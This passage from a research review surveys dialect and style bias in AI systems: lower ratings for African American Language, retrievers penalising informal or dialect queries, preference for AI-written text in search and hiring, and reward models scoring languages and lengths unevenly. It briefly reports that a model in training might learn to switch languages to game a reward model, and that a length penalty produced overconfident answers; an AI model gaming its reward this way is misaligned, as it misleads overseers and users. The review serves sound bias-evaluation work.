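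The models were small, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Their data was meant to make models helpful and harmless in general, not to correct dialect bias. The results therefore suggest that ordinary preference training leaves the bias in place, but they don't show that training can't remove it. Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had much more training, showed a different pattern, but it associated nearly all traits, good and bad, with standard English.

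Both studies used pairs of tweets that differ in more than dialect. In one pair, "Ona phn with my grandma" becomes "I'm on the phone with my grandmother". The standard version also spells out an abbreviation and uses a more formal word for the relative, so a model could be reacting to either change. A version with the dialect's grammar but standard spelling would help separate the effects.

### Newer tests of dialect

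*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 such pairs and had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. AAL tweets got worse ratings on nearly every trait, but most of the gaps were small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time. The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. Similarly, hedging in Datta and Baitalik's experiment mattered only when a judge compared two answers.

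Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the bias worse. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found the same for German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. Kondapally and colleagues present this result as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but naming a dialect is different from naming a race. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups without doing the same for dialects.

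*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on texts written for the study. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer.

| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers when the text was in AAL |
|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points |
| Educated writer | −69 points |
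| Hireable | −31 points |
| Intelligent | −18 points |
| Angry | +15 points |
| Toxic | +9 points |

All 19 models rated the AAL texts as less professional and their writers as less educated and less hireable. In the same study, giving a person a name associated with Black Americans raised the hireability rating by 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected bias against names, which is easy to check for, but not bias against dialect.

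These gaps are very large, but the experiment used only 15 pairs of texts for most judgements and 20 for anger and toxicity. Running each pair 50 times does not make up for having so few texts, as the pilot by Kim and colleagues showed. The experiment also lacked an informal version in standard English. It may be fair to rate a casual message as unprofessional in tone in any dialect, so the ratings of intelligence and hireability are stronger evidence that the models judged the writer. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

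*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found much smaller effects in ten openly available models. They tested 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with words relevant to housing, such as "reliable" or "messy". AAL raised the probability of negative words by about 17% on average. Nigerian Pidgin also raised it, while standard Nigerian English lowered it.

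As a check, they also replaced the dialect sentences with trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue. These changed the scores too, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger. For AAL, the models became more likely to produce both "dirty" and "clean", which a simple stereotype would not explain. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between negative associations and how unpredictable each variety was to the models, but it is based on only four data points, one for each variety.

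### The answers people receive

A model may associate AAL with bad traits and still give good answers to questions written in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) even found that two models' answers were slightly closer to reference texts when the instructions were in AAL or Singapore English.

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 everyday messages in ten varieties of English and had native speakers of each variety rate the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated 9% worse on understanding the message, 15% more condescending, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning. Replies to African American Language (AAL) were an exception, as they were no more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties.

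The messages were not matched in content. Some came from personal letters, others from Reddit posts, tweets or text messages, and different people rated each variety. Some of the gaps could therefore reflect the kind of message or the raters' standards. The study still has an advantage over trait ratings because it measures how the replies came across to speakers of each variety.

It also shows that a model can understand users better and still stereotype them more. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style of each message, GPT-4's replies scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's on understanding but 18% higher on stereotyping. The gap in stereotyping between standard and other varieties of English narrowed, but only because stereotyping increased more in replies to standard English.

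## Tests of search and ranking systems

In most experiments so far, the model read every text it had to judge. When there are thousands of texts, a search system often selects a few first, and the model reads only those. Many search systems rank informal passages below plainer versions of the same material, and they are worse at finding the right answer when a question is in AAL. Some also favour AI-written passages over human-written ones. The effects vary widely between systems, and most tests leave out later steps that might correct the ranking.

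### How a retriever decides what a model reads

Suppose an official asks a chatbot what the public said about cancelling subscriptions. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a *retriever* first searches the comments, and a language model then writes an answer from what the retriever found. Most modern retrievers compare embeddings. They compute one for every text in advance and one for each query q as it arrives, and give each text d the score

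s(q, d) = cos(e_q, e_d)

where e_q and e_d are the two embeddings. The retriever sorts the texts by score and passes the top few, perhaps five, to the model. The text in sixth place then has no weight at all, because the answer would be the same if nobody had written it. A better language model would not help, since it would never receive the text.

*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) says that similarity "determines discoverability". Embedding models give more weight to the start of a long document, so a comment that makes its main point in the last paragraph may be harder to find.

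Older retrievers match words instead. The best-known, BM25, scores a text higher the more of the query's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. So a search for "unfair cancellation terms" could miss the eight-word comment about cancelling by phone, unless the system first reduced words to their stems. An embedding model is more likely to find it, because the comment and the query are related in meaning.

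### One passage in ten styles

In *Writing Style Matters*, Cao (2025) tested whether a text's style affects its rank. The test used questions people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. GPT-4o rewrote every passage in nine styles, from formal and concise to informal with emojis and slang. Nine embedding models and BM25 then ranked the original and its nine rewrites by similarity to the question. A retriever that ignored style would give each of the ten versions an average rank of about 5.5.

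Most of the newer embedding models ranked the original and a version in clear, simple language highest. Among the versions about as long as the original, they ranked the informal one lowest. Among the longer versions, a casual one with personal anecdotes and an emotive one with metaphors did worst.

Cao measured each model's unfairness by multiplying the gap between its highest and lowest average ranks by the standard deviation of those ranks. BM25 scored 1.10 and the embedding model LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b scored 1.35, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which nearly always put the human original first, scored 19.29. This measure exaggerates the differences between models, because doubling every gap quadruples the score. The gte-Qwen2 score was about fourteen times LLM2Vec's, but its ranks were only about four times as spread out.

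Some of the rewrites also changed the content. A Wikipedia passage has no personal anecdotes, so GPT-4o had to invent them, which could make the passage less similar to the question. The result for the informal version is more convincing because its length barely changed. But Cao ranked the versions only against each other. Ten versions with almost identical scores would still be ranked from one to ten, so the ranks don't show whether an informal passage would rank below passages on other subjects.

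Cao also rewrote the questions in different styles. When a question was informal, most embedding models ranked the informal passage first. Three models ranked the same style of passage first whatever the question's style. Even the fairest systems were fair only for some questions. When the question was emotive, LLM2Vec's score rose to 11.79 and BM25's to 9.30.

Officials usually search in official language, so a retriever that favors text in the same style as the query would tend to show them comments that sound like their own writing. Repeating the search in casual wording would be an easy way to check for this.

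Style matching can also favour short texts. In another test, Cao compared correct answers from four language models with reference answers. Most embedding models rated the briefest answers, such as "Fifty Pills" for the name of a film, as most similar because the reference answers were also brief. In the Canadian audit, style matching would instead have favoured longer, more formal responses.

Real dialect can make documents even harder to find. In *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval*, Litschko, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used standard German queries to search Wikipedia articles in seven regional languages and dialects of Germany. Word matching worked poorly because spellings vary. Munich, for example, is "Minga" in Bavarian and "Minche" in Rhine Franconian. Neural models trained on standard German did not transfer well either.

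### Informal and misspelt queries

A searcher's writing style can also put them at a disadvantage. In *Out of Style* (2025), Cao, Bhandari and colleagues rewrote questions from four collections to make them less formal, harder to read, more polite or ungrammatical. They measured how well two embedding models placed passages containing the answer in their top five results.

Performance fell by an average of 16.7% for one model, Contriever, and 13.3% for the other, ModernBERT Embed. On average, typos lowered performance by 18.5% and politeness lowered it by 6.5%. Contriever had the largest drop, 40.4%, with informal questions on one collection, while ModernBERT Embed dropped 15.6% on the same test.

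The informal questions also contained filler. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Cao and colleagues argue that length does not explain the drops, because questions translated into Afrikaans and back became slightly shorter and still did badly. This shows that other changes can do harm, but it doesn't rule out harm from the filler. Each word also had a 20% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than in the experiment on public comments. One misspelt name can ruin a short query, while a long comment has many other words that identify its subject.

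The rewrites affected the retriever more than the language model that followed it. On one collection, they lowered the accuracy of answers by 22.5% when the model relied on retrieved passages and by 10.8% when it answered without them. Informal wording barely affected the answers produced without retrieval.

### Health questions in AAL

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of dialect on BM25 and five embedding models, most of them newer than those in Cao's test. The retrievers had to find the reply to each patient's question among 112,165 replies by doctors on an online health platform.

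One dataset contained 4,999 questions in mainstream English, and a program had rewritten each one three times with features of AAL. The other contained natural questions from different patients, 647 that a classifier had labelled as AAL and 659 in mainstream English. Each question's score was 1 divided by the rank of the right reply, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5.

The table shows how far the average score for AAL fell below the score for mainstream English. The last column shows how much the score changed when GPT-5-mini translated the natural AAL questions into mainstream English.

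| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, natural questions | Change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | +0.032 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | +0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | +0.023 |

All six retrievers did worse on AAL in both datasets, although BGE-large's gap on natural questions could be due to chance. A gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply fell from first to second place for one question in ten and the other ranks stayed the same.

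On average, the gap was about 1.7 times as large on natural questions. Tang and colleagues say this tendency held for all the retrievers, but BGE-large's gap was smaller on natural questions, while Qwen3's was more than three times as large. They conclude that dialect alone causes a disparity and that AAL speakers may be at an even greater disadvantage in practice.

The translations cast doubt on the second part of that conclusion. If dialect caused the gap on natural questions, translating them should have closed much of it, but translation made no difference for Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI's model. Their gaps therefore probably come mostly from what the patients asked or how much they wrote. The median AAL question was 309 characters long, compared with 358 for mainstream English. Translation may have lost medical details, which could have hidden some of the benefit of removing the dialect.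 Even so, Tang and colleagues estimate from this test that the dialect itself changes these three retrievers' scores on natural questions by no more than about 0.015.

Another problem is that the classifier probably picks up typing errors and non-native English as well as dialect. Before the test, the researchers removed nine entries that it had labeled AAL because they were blank or very short, including "zzxczxc" and "i wana pregnent". They removed none from the mainstream group.

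The rewritten questions avoid these differences between patients, but Tang and colleagues caution that noise in the rewrites probably inflates the gap. The program produced real features of AAL, such as "y'all", but also errors that do not belong to the dialect. It changed "I have a problem with my gum" to "She have a problem with for me gum", which also changes who the patient is. The results are good evidence that retrievers handle irregular text worse, but weaker evidence that they penalise AAL as its speakers write it.

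Tang and colleagues also found that a query's wording can affect which opinions a search returns. They wrote left-leaning and right-leaning questions about the same news stories, and all six retrievers returned slightly more articles with the same leaning as the question. Some of this is reasonable, because a question about job losses and one about poverty ask for different information. But an official who searches a consultation for "burdens on business" will see a different selection of views from one who searches for "unfair to customers".

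### AI-written and human-written passages

According to *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Dai and colleagues were the first to find that common embedding-based retrievers rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with similar meaning. Researchers call this *source bias*.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result with four older retrievers, using two collections that paired each human passage with a Llama 2 rewrite. They then compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions matched with relevant passages. Before training, Contriever favoured human text. On a collection of scientific claims, it ranked a correct human passage first for 27.7% of queries and a correct AI-written one first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Retrievers can therefore acquire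 a preference for AI-written text in training, and not all of them have it.

A broader test supports this. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels, such as those in MS MARCO, favoured AI-written text on every collection. On average, AI-written passages took about 55% of the top five places (range 50.5% to 67%), with higher places counting for more. An even split would have been 50%. The preference remained when the researchers lengthened the AI-written passages, which had often been shorter than the originals.

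General-purpose embedding models were less consistent. GTE favoured AI-written text on 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12. In Cao's test, only one of the nine embedding models favoured GPT-4o's plain rewrite over the Wikipedia original. An agency would therefore have to test its own retriever to know whether it has this bias.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found that four search systems that match words favoured human-written documents when people wrote the queries and AI-written documents when GPT-4 rephrased the queries. If officials let a chatbot write their searches, comments written with a chatbot may be easier to find.

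### Models that choose between two texts

The preference for AI-written text can be much stronger when a language model has to choose between two texts. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between a human-written description and an AI-written one of the same product, research paper or film. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the data for five models that had each been used both to write descriptions and to choose between them. These models chose the AI-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

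The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. If GPT-4's descriptions had simply been better advertisements, the human judges should have preferred them too.

Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Many of their choices depended on which text came first, although the experiment showed each pair in both orders to balance this out.

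Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, report that AI models strongly prefer AI-written text in hiring too. They took 2,245 human résumés, removed the opening summary from each, and had models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, and picked the stronger. After adjusting for writing quality, they report a bias of 67% to 82% for the major models. The bias is the difference between the two selection rates, so at 82% a model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

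These figures probably overstate the effect of style. The models wrote new summaries from the candidate's whole work history instead of rewriting the human ones, so they could include achievements that the candidate had left out. One human summary was three words long. Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, but those measures can't fully capture which facts a summary contains. Having a model reword each human summary without seeing the rest of the résumé would be a better test of style.

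The preference also depends on the task. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model judged how relevant documents were to a search, and it did not generally score AI-rewritten documents higher than the originals. Relevance to a query is a narrower question than which product or candidate sounds better, so style may affect the judgment less.

### Writing without AI help

These results suggest that people who write without AI help face a small disadvantage in some searches and possibly a large one when a model compares their text directly with AI-written text. Because a shortlist has a fixed number of places, they can lose theirs when other people start using AI. If half the commenters in a consultation polished their comments with a chatbot, a retriever with source bias would rank some of the other comments below the cut-off.

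People could defend themselves by writing with a chatbot, and which one they used might not matter much, since the models in Żatuchin's analysis largely favoured the same style. This could also help people writing in a second language. But a chatbot may change what people mean, and the public would have to adapt instead of the agency.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to public comments. The human texts in these tests were mostly edited prose, such as encyclopaedia passages, paper abstracts and product descriptions. A hurried eight-word comment differs much more from a chatbot's version of it than edited prose does, so the gap in ranking could be wider. It could be narrower if an official searching the comments used plain, casual words.

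### Whether reranking repairs the order

Many search systems have a second stage, in which a slower model called a *reranker* reads the query together with each of the top results, perhaps the first 100, and reorders them. Cao, Tang and colleagues, and Xion and Nejdl measured only the first stage, so their results do not show which texts a system with a reranker would pass to the language model.

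Reranking can help a good deal if the right text is still among the results. Cao and colleagues found that Contriever's loss from typos was about 22% in the top five results but 12% in the top 100, so many relevant passages were still retrieved, only ranked lower. Adding a reranker improved retrieval by 16.6% for the rewritten questions and 7.4% for the originals, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it.

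A reranker might also reduce source bias. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a GPT model showed no significant preference for AI-written passages when its instructions stressed how well each passage would help answer the question. But the preference remained in some tests, and a reranker that favors polished prose could worsen the first stage's bias.

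A reranker cannot recover a text that the first stage left out. Litschko and colleagues reranked the top 100 results from BM25, so an article whose dialect spelling kept it out of the 100 could not benefit from reranking. The length of the first list therefore matters as much as the quality of the reranker.

The tests also mostly measure whether a system finds one correct passage, while an official reading a consultation wants the full range of views. A retriever could find the right passage for nearly every factual question and still return five polished versions of the same complaint. Rewriting single comments within a large set, which is also how summaries should be tested, would be a more relevant test if it covered every stage from search to final answer. Systems that process every response, as Canada's did when it sorted them into themes, avoid the retrieval problem but can still lose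 a comment at a later stage.

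## Tests of reward models

A reward model scores the answers that a language model writes, and developers then train the language model to score higher. In the largest test of African American Language (AAL), reward models gave lower scores to answers that a program had rewritten in AAL, but showed no consistent bias against AAL that people had written. Changing only the dialect of the question had small effects in both directions. Answers in less common languages often scored higher than the same answers in English. These tests show which styles a model learns to write in, but they are much weaker evidence of whether developers take account of people who write in those styles.

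### From a score to a trained model

A reward model learns from preference labels. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater choosing answer a over answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training then adjusts the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

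π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, π is the probability after training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give the same answer in AAL or in mainstream English, and the AAL version scores 0.2 lower. If β is 0.1, the mainstream version becomes exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the AAL version. If β is 1, it becomes only about 1.2 times as likely. A small bias in the scores can therefore become a large one in the trained model. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can also produce different trained models.

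If a reward model adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, that amount cancels out of the formula. A bias therefore affects this kind of training only if it changes the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A bias that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping every conversation that scores above a cut-off.

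In both formulas, the reward model scores the language model's answer. The people who supply preference labels choose between answers, and the reward model's input includes nothing they write unless it is part of the prompt. A low score for an answer in AAL therefore does not mean that feedback from an AAL speaker gets little weight. Whether the labels capture that speaker's preferences is a separate question.

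Researchers usually test a reward model on prompts that each come with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher, and guessing would get 50%. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, includes choices that people made, but in some of its pairs the chosen answer is the one from a stronger model. Accuracy on RewardBench therefore only partly measures agreement with people.

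### Answers rewritten in AAL

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). Some were chat models trained directly on preference labels. Such a model's score for an answer can be calculated from how much that training raised the answer's probability.

The researchers started with RewardBench, which is mostly in mainstream English, and removed the programming questions. For the remaining 1,843 items, a program rewrote the prompt and both answers in AAL. It first applied ten grammar rules, which changed "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and then ten rules that respell words to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked both sets of rules in earlier studies. In one, they rated rewritten social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

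The researchers also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Most paired a tweet in AAL with a rewrite of it in mainstream English. The pairs had no prompts or rejected answers, so the researchers could not use them to measure accuracy.

All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version of RewardBench. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Individual models lost 1 to 7 points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the question about the partner's PIN, one model scored a refusal highest in mainstream English but "1234" highest in AAL. Another model erred toward caution. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, it scored a sympathetic answer highest in mainstream English but a flat refusal highest in AAL.

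The prompt and the answers changed together, so the test can't show which change caused the loss. In practice, someone who writes in AAL will usually get answers in mainstream English. A more realistic test would put the prompt in AAL and leave both answers unchanged.

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of matching texts in mainstream English and AAL. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, and a positive number means the mainstream version scored higher. The averages come from the results for each model.

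| Comparison | Range across 17 models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer, rewritten by a program | +0.44 to +1.03 | +0.68 |
| Texts written by people, no prompt | −0.65 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
| Answers to an AAL prompt | +0.34 to +0.85 | +0.57 |
| Answers to a mainstream prompt | +0.39 to +0.96 | +0.62 |

Every model scored mainstream English higher on the program's texts. On the human-written texts, six models did so, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no clear difference. A second measure used a classifier to rate how strongly each text resembled AAL. Nine models gave lower scores to the human-written texts that most resembled AAL, and eight gave them higher scores.

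Mire and colleagues think the results differ partly because tweets without prompts are unlike the texts that reward models learn from. The direction of the rewriting could also explain the difference. In the program's pairs the AAL version is the rewrite, while in most of the human pairs the mainstream version is. If reward models give lower scores to rewritten text of any kind, this would lower AAL's scores relative to mainstream English in the first set and raise them in the second. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues proposed could test this. A program would turn the AAL answers back into mainstream English, and researchers would compare the two rewritten versions. Until someone does this, the large gaps in the first row are weak evidence of a bias against AAL as people write it.

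The last two rows show that the models mostly did not favour answers in the same dialect as the prompt. The advantage for mainstream answers was nearly as large when the prompt was in AAL as when it was in mainstream English. Training with these reward models would therefore tend to steer conversations with AAL speakers towards mainstream English, although these answers also came from the program, so the same doubt applies.

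This steering toward mainstream English may not be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite research that found AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Fleisig and colleagues also found more stereotyping when they told GPT models to match the style of users' messages. A developer could reasonably decide to answer everyone in mainstream English unless they ask for something else. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because people who ask in AAL need the better answer as much as anyone else does.

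### Questions rewritten in AAL

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) followed AAL through the stages of building a language model. In pretraining, matching AAL and mainstream texts changed models in less similar ways than unrelated mainstream texts did. To test reward models, Yang took 1,200 problems in programming, logic, maths and planning, each in mainstream English and in AAL, and attached the same correct answer to both versions, so only the question differed. Ten reward models scored the answers.

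Dialect made a statistically significant difference for eight of the ten models. Five gave higher scores when the problem was in mainstream English, and three when it was in AAL. Averaged over the models, programming problems scored 0.43 points higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher in AAL. The difference for maths was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the programming gap was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

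Yang calls this an "incoherent dialect bias", which fits the results better than the paper's statement elsewhere that reward models penalise dialect in context. The result may matter little for training, where AAL's effect would cancel out if it raised or lowered all the scores for a question equally. The test could not show whether AAL changed the gap between a good and a bad answer to the same question, because each pair had two questions and one answer.

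In a second test, Yang gave the reward models the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score words and word fragments as answers. Nine of the ten models gave higher average scores to those found only in AAL texts than to those found only in mainstream texts, and the overall difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

This is poor evidence of a preference for AAL, because the two lists differ in more than dialect. The dialect fragments included "Wanna" and "lil", and the mainstream ones included "Calculate" and "regardless". "Calculate" is an odd reply to a casual question about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model could score it lower for that reason. The test does show that a reward model can score individual dialect words well but still score a whole text in the dialect lower. Testing a model on a list of words would therefore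 be a bad way to check it for dialect bias.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Translation also changes the form of an answer while keeping its content. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench and professional translations of it to get the same instructions and answers in 23 languages. Four reward models and four LLM judges scored every version.

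All eight gave significantly different average scores to different languages. On the judges' five-point scale, the averages ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models gave English the lowest average and Greek the highest. In general, answers scored higher in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average reward score was −0.81.

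Pairwise accuracy can miss such a shift. Suppose a reward model adds an amount b to every answer in some language. When it compares two answers in that language, the difference is

(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b) = r₁ − r₂

so the ranking, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same. But if a filter accepts every answer that scores above a fixed threshold T, it now checks whether r + b > T, and more answers in that language pass.

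In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a reward model called Skywork-LLaMA-8B correctly ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs on prompts about safety. When the researchers set a single threshold at the median score, the model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, even though the answers were translations of each other.

One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

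The paper's analysis of scores used only the rejected answers, which may explain part of the result. A model that understands a language less well could miss the flaws in a bad answer and score it too high, without being generous to that language in general. Accuracy on chat prompts gives this some support, since the same Skywork model ranked 99% of English pairs correctly but only 74% of Hebrew pairs. Missed flaws are unlikely to explain everything, though, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%. Scoring the chosen answers as well would show whether the model gives higher scores to all answers in some languages or only to the bad ones.

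Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model in training might learn to raise its score by switching languages. They can't tell from their test whether this would happen, because they translated each instruction along with its answers. A bonus for every answer to a Ukrainian prompt would cancel out in training. The risk arises only if a Ukrainian answer to an English prompt scores higher than an English answer to the same prompt.

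*Fairness or Fluency?* made a similar comparison with LLM judges, which chose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, the judges usually favoured the English answer. The paper also cites several studies in which judges grading one text at a time gave lower scores to texts in less common languages, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. Rarity alone therefore does not predict whether a text will score high or low.

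Setting a separate threshold for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by about 61% on average. But this requires software that can identify the language, and people often mix languages. When the researchers wrapped Hindi prompts in English, an identification tool labelled 44% of them as English. Applying the English threshold to the mixed prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%. Setting a separate threshold for AAL would be even harder, because dialect classifiers can confuse AAL with typing errors, as the test of health searches suggested.

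### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known style bias in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it as a tendency to give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful. The paper also examines paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, all common in chatbots' answers.

Newer reward models do not all share the preference for length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct answer, both about 180 words long, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An older model did little better than chance at scoring the correct answer above the wrong one when their lengths were similar, but often did so when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and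 sometimes scored the short wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

Hedging had a more consistent effect. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

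To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal representation of each text, a list of numbers h. They averaged the representations of long answers and of short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models had to choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, which is closer to how developers use them, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04.

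But removing one preference can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its results on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty was the cause. One plausible reason is that dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer.

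A test on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed this, because the overconfident answers appeared only after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend that developers also check the answers that result from training or selection for length, confidence and agreement with the user, as well as correctness.

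## Why style changes how much a text counts

There are several rival explanations for why models treat texts with the same content differently. Search systems may favour predictable wording, or they may have learned from their training data that relevant passages are usually polished. Models may also learn less well from varieties of English that they are rarely trained on, and short summaries leave out unusual texts of every kind. The evidence is strongest for the effect of training data, though it comes almost entirely from search systems. Whatever the cause, a group can lose many places because of even a small penalty when only a few texts are selected.

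### Predictable text

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. AI-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to pick likely words.

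In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues argue that retrievers built from language models score predictable text as more relevant than it is. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several "temperatures", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, and a retriever called ANCE scored them as more relevant. On all three collections tested, the correlation between average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) and average relevance score was below −0.8.

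The rewrites might still have differed slightly in meaning, so the researchers also used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity only from whether a person or an AI wrote it. The second relates the retriever's score to that prediction. With just two kinds of writer, the estimate comes down to one fraction:

effect = (average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity)

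Each AI passage is a rewrite of a human one, so differences in subject largely cancel out. But the method assumes that perplexity is the only difference between the AI and human passages that affects the score. If the AI versions also have a clearer structure or more specific words, the formula attributes the effect of those features to perplexity too.

The estimates were also less consistent than the paper's conclusion suggests. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 estimates had the expected sign, but only 10 were statistically significant, including just one of the six for scientific papers. Wang and colleagues call the effect "relatively weak" but point out that even a slight difference in scores can change a ranking.

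Wang and colleagues also offer a theory of why these retrievers give higher relevance scores to passages whose words are easier to predict. The retrievers start as language models trained to fill in missing words, then learn to match passages to queries. Under simplified conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of training push a passage's embedding in related directions, so a change that makes its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. One condition is that the embeddings of a query and a relevant passage point in exactly the same direction, which real retrievers only approximate.

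Their correction subtracts the estimated effect:

corrected score = score − effect × perplexity

The effect is usually negative, so this raises the scores of unpredictable passages most. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect from 128 examples of general web search and applied it to all three collections. The table averages their results over the six retrievers. Each number is the difference between how well the human and AI versions ranked, as a percentage of the average of the two. A negative number means the AI versions ranked higher.

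| Collection | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| General web search | −28.5 | +6.6 |
| Covid-19 research | −54.1 | −24.2 |
| Scientific papers | −8.4 | +19.0 |

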